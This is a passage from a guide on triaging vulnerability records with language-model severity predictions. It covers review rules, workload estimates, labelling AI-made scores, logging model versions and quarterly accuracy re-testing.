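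Reviewers can also score the doubtful metrics from the vendor's advisory before they see the model's answer. Research cited in *Trusting the Tool* found that asking people to decide first reduces over-reliance. Their answers will still be imperfect, since the CVSS users surveyed by Wunder and colleagues often contradicted their own earlier scores.

### Too many alerts

Sending everything to a person causes alert fatigue when false alarms and unread alerts exceed what a team can handle. In one large operations centre cited by *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to real attacks. At that rate, a detector that catches every attack and wrongly flags 1% of harmless events would raise about 100 false alarms for each real attack.

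The problem is milder for predicted Critical labels, about half of which are wrong. But even a correct flag often brings no visible benefit, because attackers exploit only a small share of severe flaws in any month. Analysts who rarely see a flag make a difference may stop reading the flags carefully.

Full automation has its own cost. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) simulated responses to 73 attack cases, using a language model's verdicts:

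| | Person reviews every alert | Automatic at 0.8 confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks contained | 32 | 17 |
| Median time to contain | 28.7 minutes | 8.9 minutes |
| Reviews per day | 76 | 6 |
| Wrongful actions per day | Not reported | 2 of 16 |

Automation was faster but contained about half as many attacks, partly because it closed every alert that the model classified as harmless. Raising the threshold to 0.95 reduced wrongful actions only from 2 to 1.3 a day. These were alerts in a simulation, not CVE records, but triage teams probably shouldn't close a CVE report only because a model classifies it as harmless.

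### A doubtful label or none

Leaving records unlabelled also means that a team finds fewer Critical flaws in the same time. In the earlier example, 132 of 1,000 records are Critical and the team has time to check 208. If it checked the 208 that the fine-tuned Phi-3.5 flags, it would find 102 of the Critical flaws, almost four times the 27 or so it would find by picking records at random.

When a model fills a blank severity field with a wrong "Medium", the record looks finished, and people can no longer see that it still needs an assessment. A team can avoid most of this harm by using predictions to order its work while keeping each record marked "unscored" until someone has checked it.

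### A review rule for 1,000 records

The known error patterns suggest five reasons to check a prediction. They aren't equally good at finding mistakes:

| Reason to check | Records per 1,000 | Wrong labels among them | Wrong labels in a random group of the same size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted Critical | 208 | 106 | 63 |
| Two models give different tiers | at least 145 | at least 59 | at least 44 |
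| Description under about 194 characters | 250 | 96 | 75 |
| Rare weakness type | 83 by the NVD's label | 77 (weakness type) | 24 |
| Unverified source | No published count | Unknown | Unknown |

A predicted rating of Critical is the best of the three severity signals. Dixit and colleagues recommend checking a predicted score of 9.8 before it moves a record to the front of the queue. The model gives that score to 200 of the 208 records it predicts are Critical, so a team could simply check all 208. Short text is a weaker signal, since checking 250 short descriptions finds only about 21 more errors than checking 250 random ones.

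A team can't directly apply the row for rare weakness types, because it depends on the reference label, which a new record doesn't have. The model's prediction doesn't identify these flaws either, since it usually gives them a common type. As a partial substitute, a team can check records that the word-count baseline classifies as "other", or where the baseline and the model disagree about the weakness type. It is not known how many rare types this would catch.

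A practical rule puts the checks in order:

1. Remove rejected records and flaws in software the organisation doesn't run. Send known exploited flaws straight to patching, whatever their predicted severity.
2. Look for a vendor advisory, a code fix or confirmation from the developers. If there is none, find out whether the flaw exists before debating its score, since fabricated records can look severe.
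3. Check every predicted Critical before it triggers an urgent deadline.
4. Check records for which the two models give different tiers.
5. Check very short descriptions and suspected rare types, starting with internet-facing systems.
6. Check a random sample of everything else.

For 1,000 records left after the first two steps, the workload would be roughly:

| Check | Additional records |
|---|---|
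| Predicted Critical | 208 |
| Different tiers | 115 |
| Short description | 170 |
| Random sample | 50 |
| Total | about 540 |

At 10 minutes each, these checks would take about 90 hours. If only one short description in five concerned an internet-facing system and the team skipped the other short descriptions, about 410 checks would remain, taking 68 hours. These totals exclude suspected rare types and the time spent verifying sources.

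The estimate assumes that the reasons overlap only by chance and that the models disagree as rarely as the published figures allow. Without those assumptions, the first three checks could cover from 250 to 845 records. A team can get a better estimate by running both models on its own records for a month.

Checking only the Critical predictions would correct 106 of the 301 wrong tiers, if reviewers always chose the reference tier. That would leave 195 errors among the other 792 records, including the roughly 30 Critical flaws that were given a lower label. The random sample is used to estimate how common such errors are. With 50 records, the margin of error is about 13 percentage points, so combining several months of samples would give a more precise estimate.

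### Marking predictions and logging versions

Anyone who later sees a label needs to know that a model predicted it. GCVE's *BCP-05-X-01* (2026), a standard for marking AI-made content in vulnerability records, has fields for this:

| Field | Possible content | Example for VLAI |
|---|---|---|
| Level of AI involvement | None, assisted, augmented, generated | Generated |
| Human review | None, partial, full | None |
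| Model name and version | Free text | VLAI Severity, d21514a |

Dulaunoy (2026), in *GCVE*, recommends leaving the source record unchanged and storing predictions in separate fields. He warns that AI enrichment can overstate severity and says users should treat an unreviewed label as a triage signal.

The marking can still get lost if software doesn't support the standard and discards the annotation. GCVE's bulk data also stores the predicted severity and the note explaining its origin in separate fields, so if a tool copies only the severity, its users couldn't tell that it was predicted. Teams that import the data should test that both fields are kept.

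A useful log entry contains the description at the time of the prediction, the model version, the predicted metrics, the confidence, the temperature and threshold in use, and the reviewer's decision. CNAs edit their records, so without the saved description a later reader might blame the model for missing a sentence that was added after the prediction.

### Re-testing every quarter

A model that was accurate last year may not be accurate on new records. Each quarter, a team can compare the predictions it logged when records were published with the labels that arrived later. The team shouldn't rerun the current model on old records, because it may have been retrained on their labels.

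NIST now labels its priority groups first, so waiting for its labels produces a skewed sample. A fairer test uses a random sample that two people label independently, without seeing the prediction. With 400 records, the margin of error for a tier accuracy of 70% is about 4.5 points, and a change of less than about 6 points between two quarterly samples of that size could be chance. Recall for Critical is harder to measure because only about 53 of the 400 records would be Critical flaws, which gives a margin of about 11 points.

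The same sample can correct totals. *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* describes prediction-powered inference, which adjusts an estimate from many predictions by the errors found in a smaller labelled sample. If a model labels 20.8% of the records from one quarter Critical and the sample shows that this share is 7.6 points too high, the corrected share is 13.2%. The correction gives managers a better count of severe flaws but doesn't show which labels are wrong.

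The quarterly results should also include the calibration error, the share of records sent for review, and how often reviewers changed a label. If reviewers almost never change one, the model may have improved or they may have stopped looking closely. A supervisor could help determine which by adding a few records with deliberately wrong predictions and removing them later.

Thresholds should also be tested on records that weren't used to choose them. Heo and colleagues chose their thresholds on 62 records and tested them on 58 others. When they resampled the first group, the strictest threshold ranged from 0.43 to 0.94, so a few dozen records are too few to set it precisely. A team can choose its threshold on one quarter's records and test it on the next quarter's.
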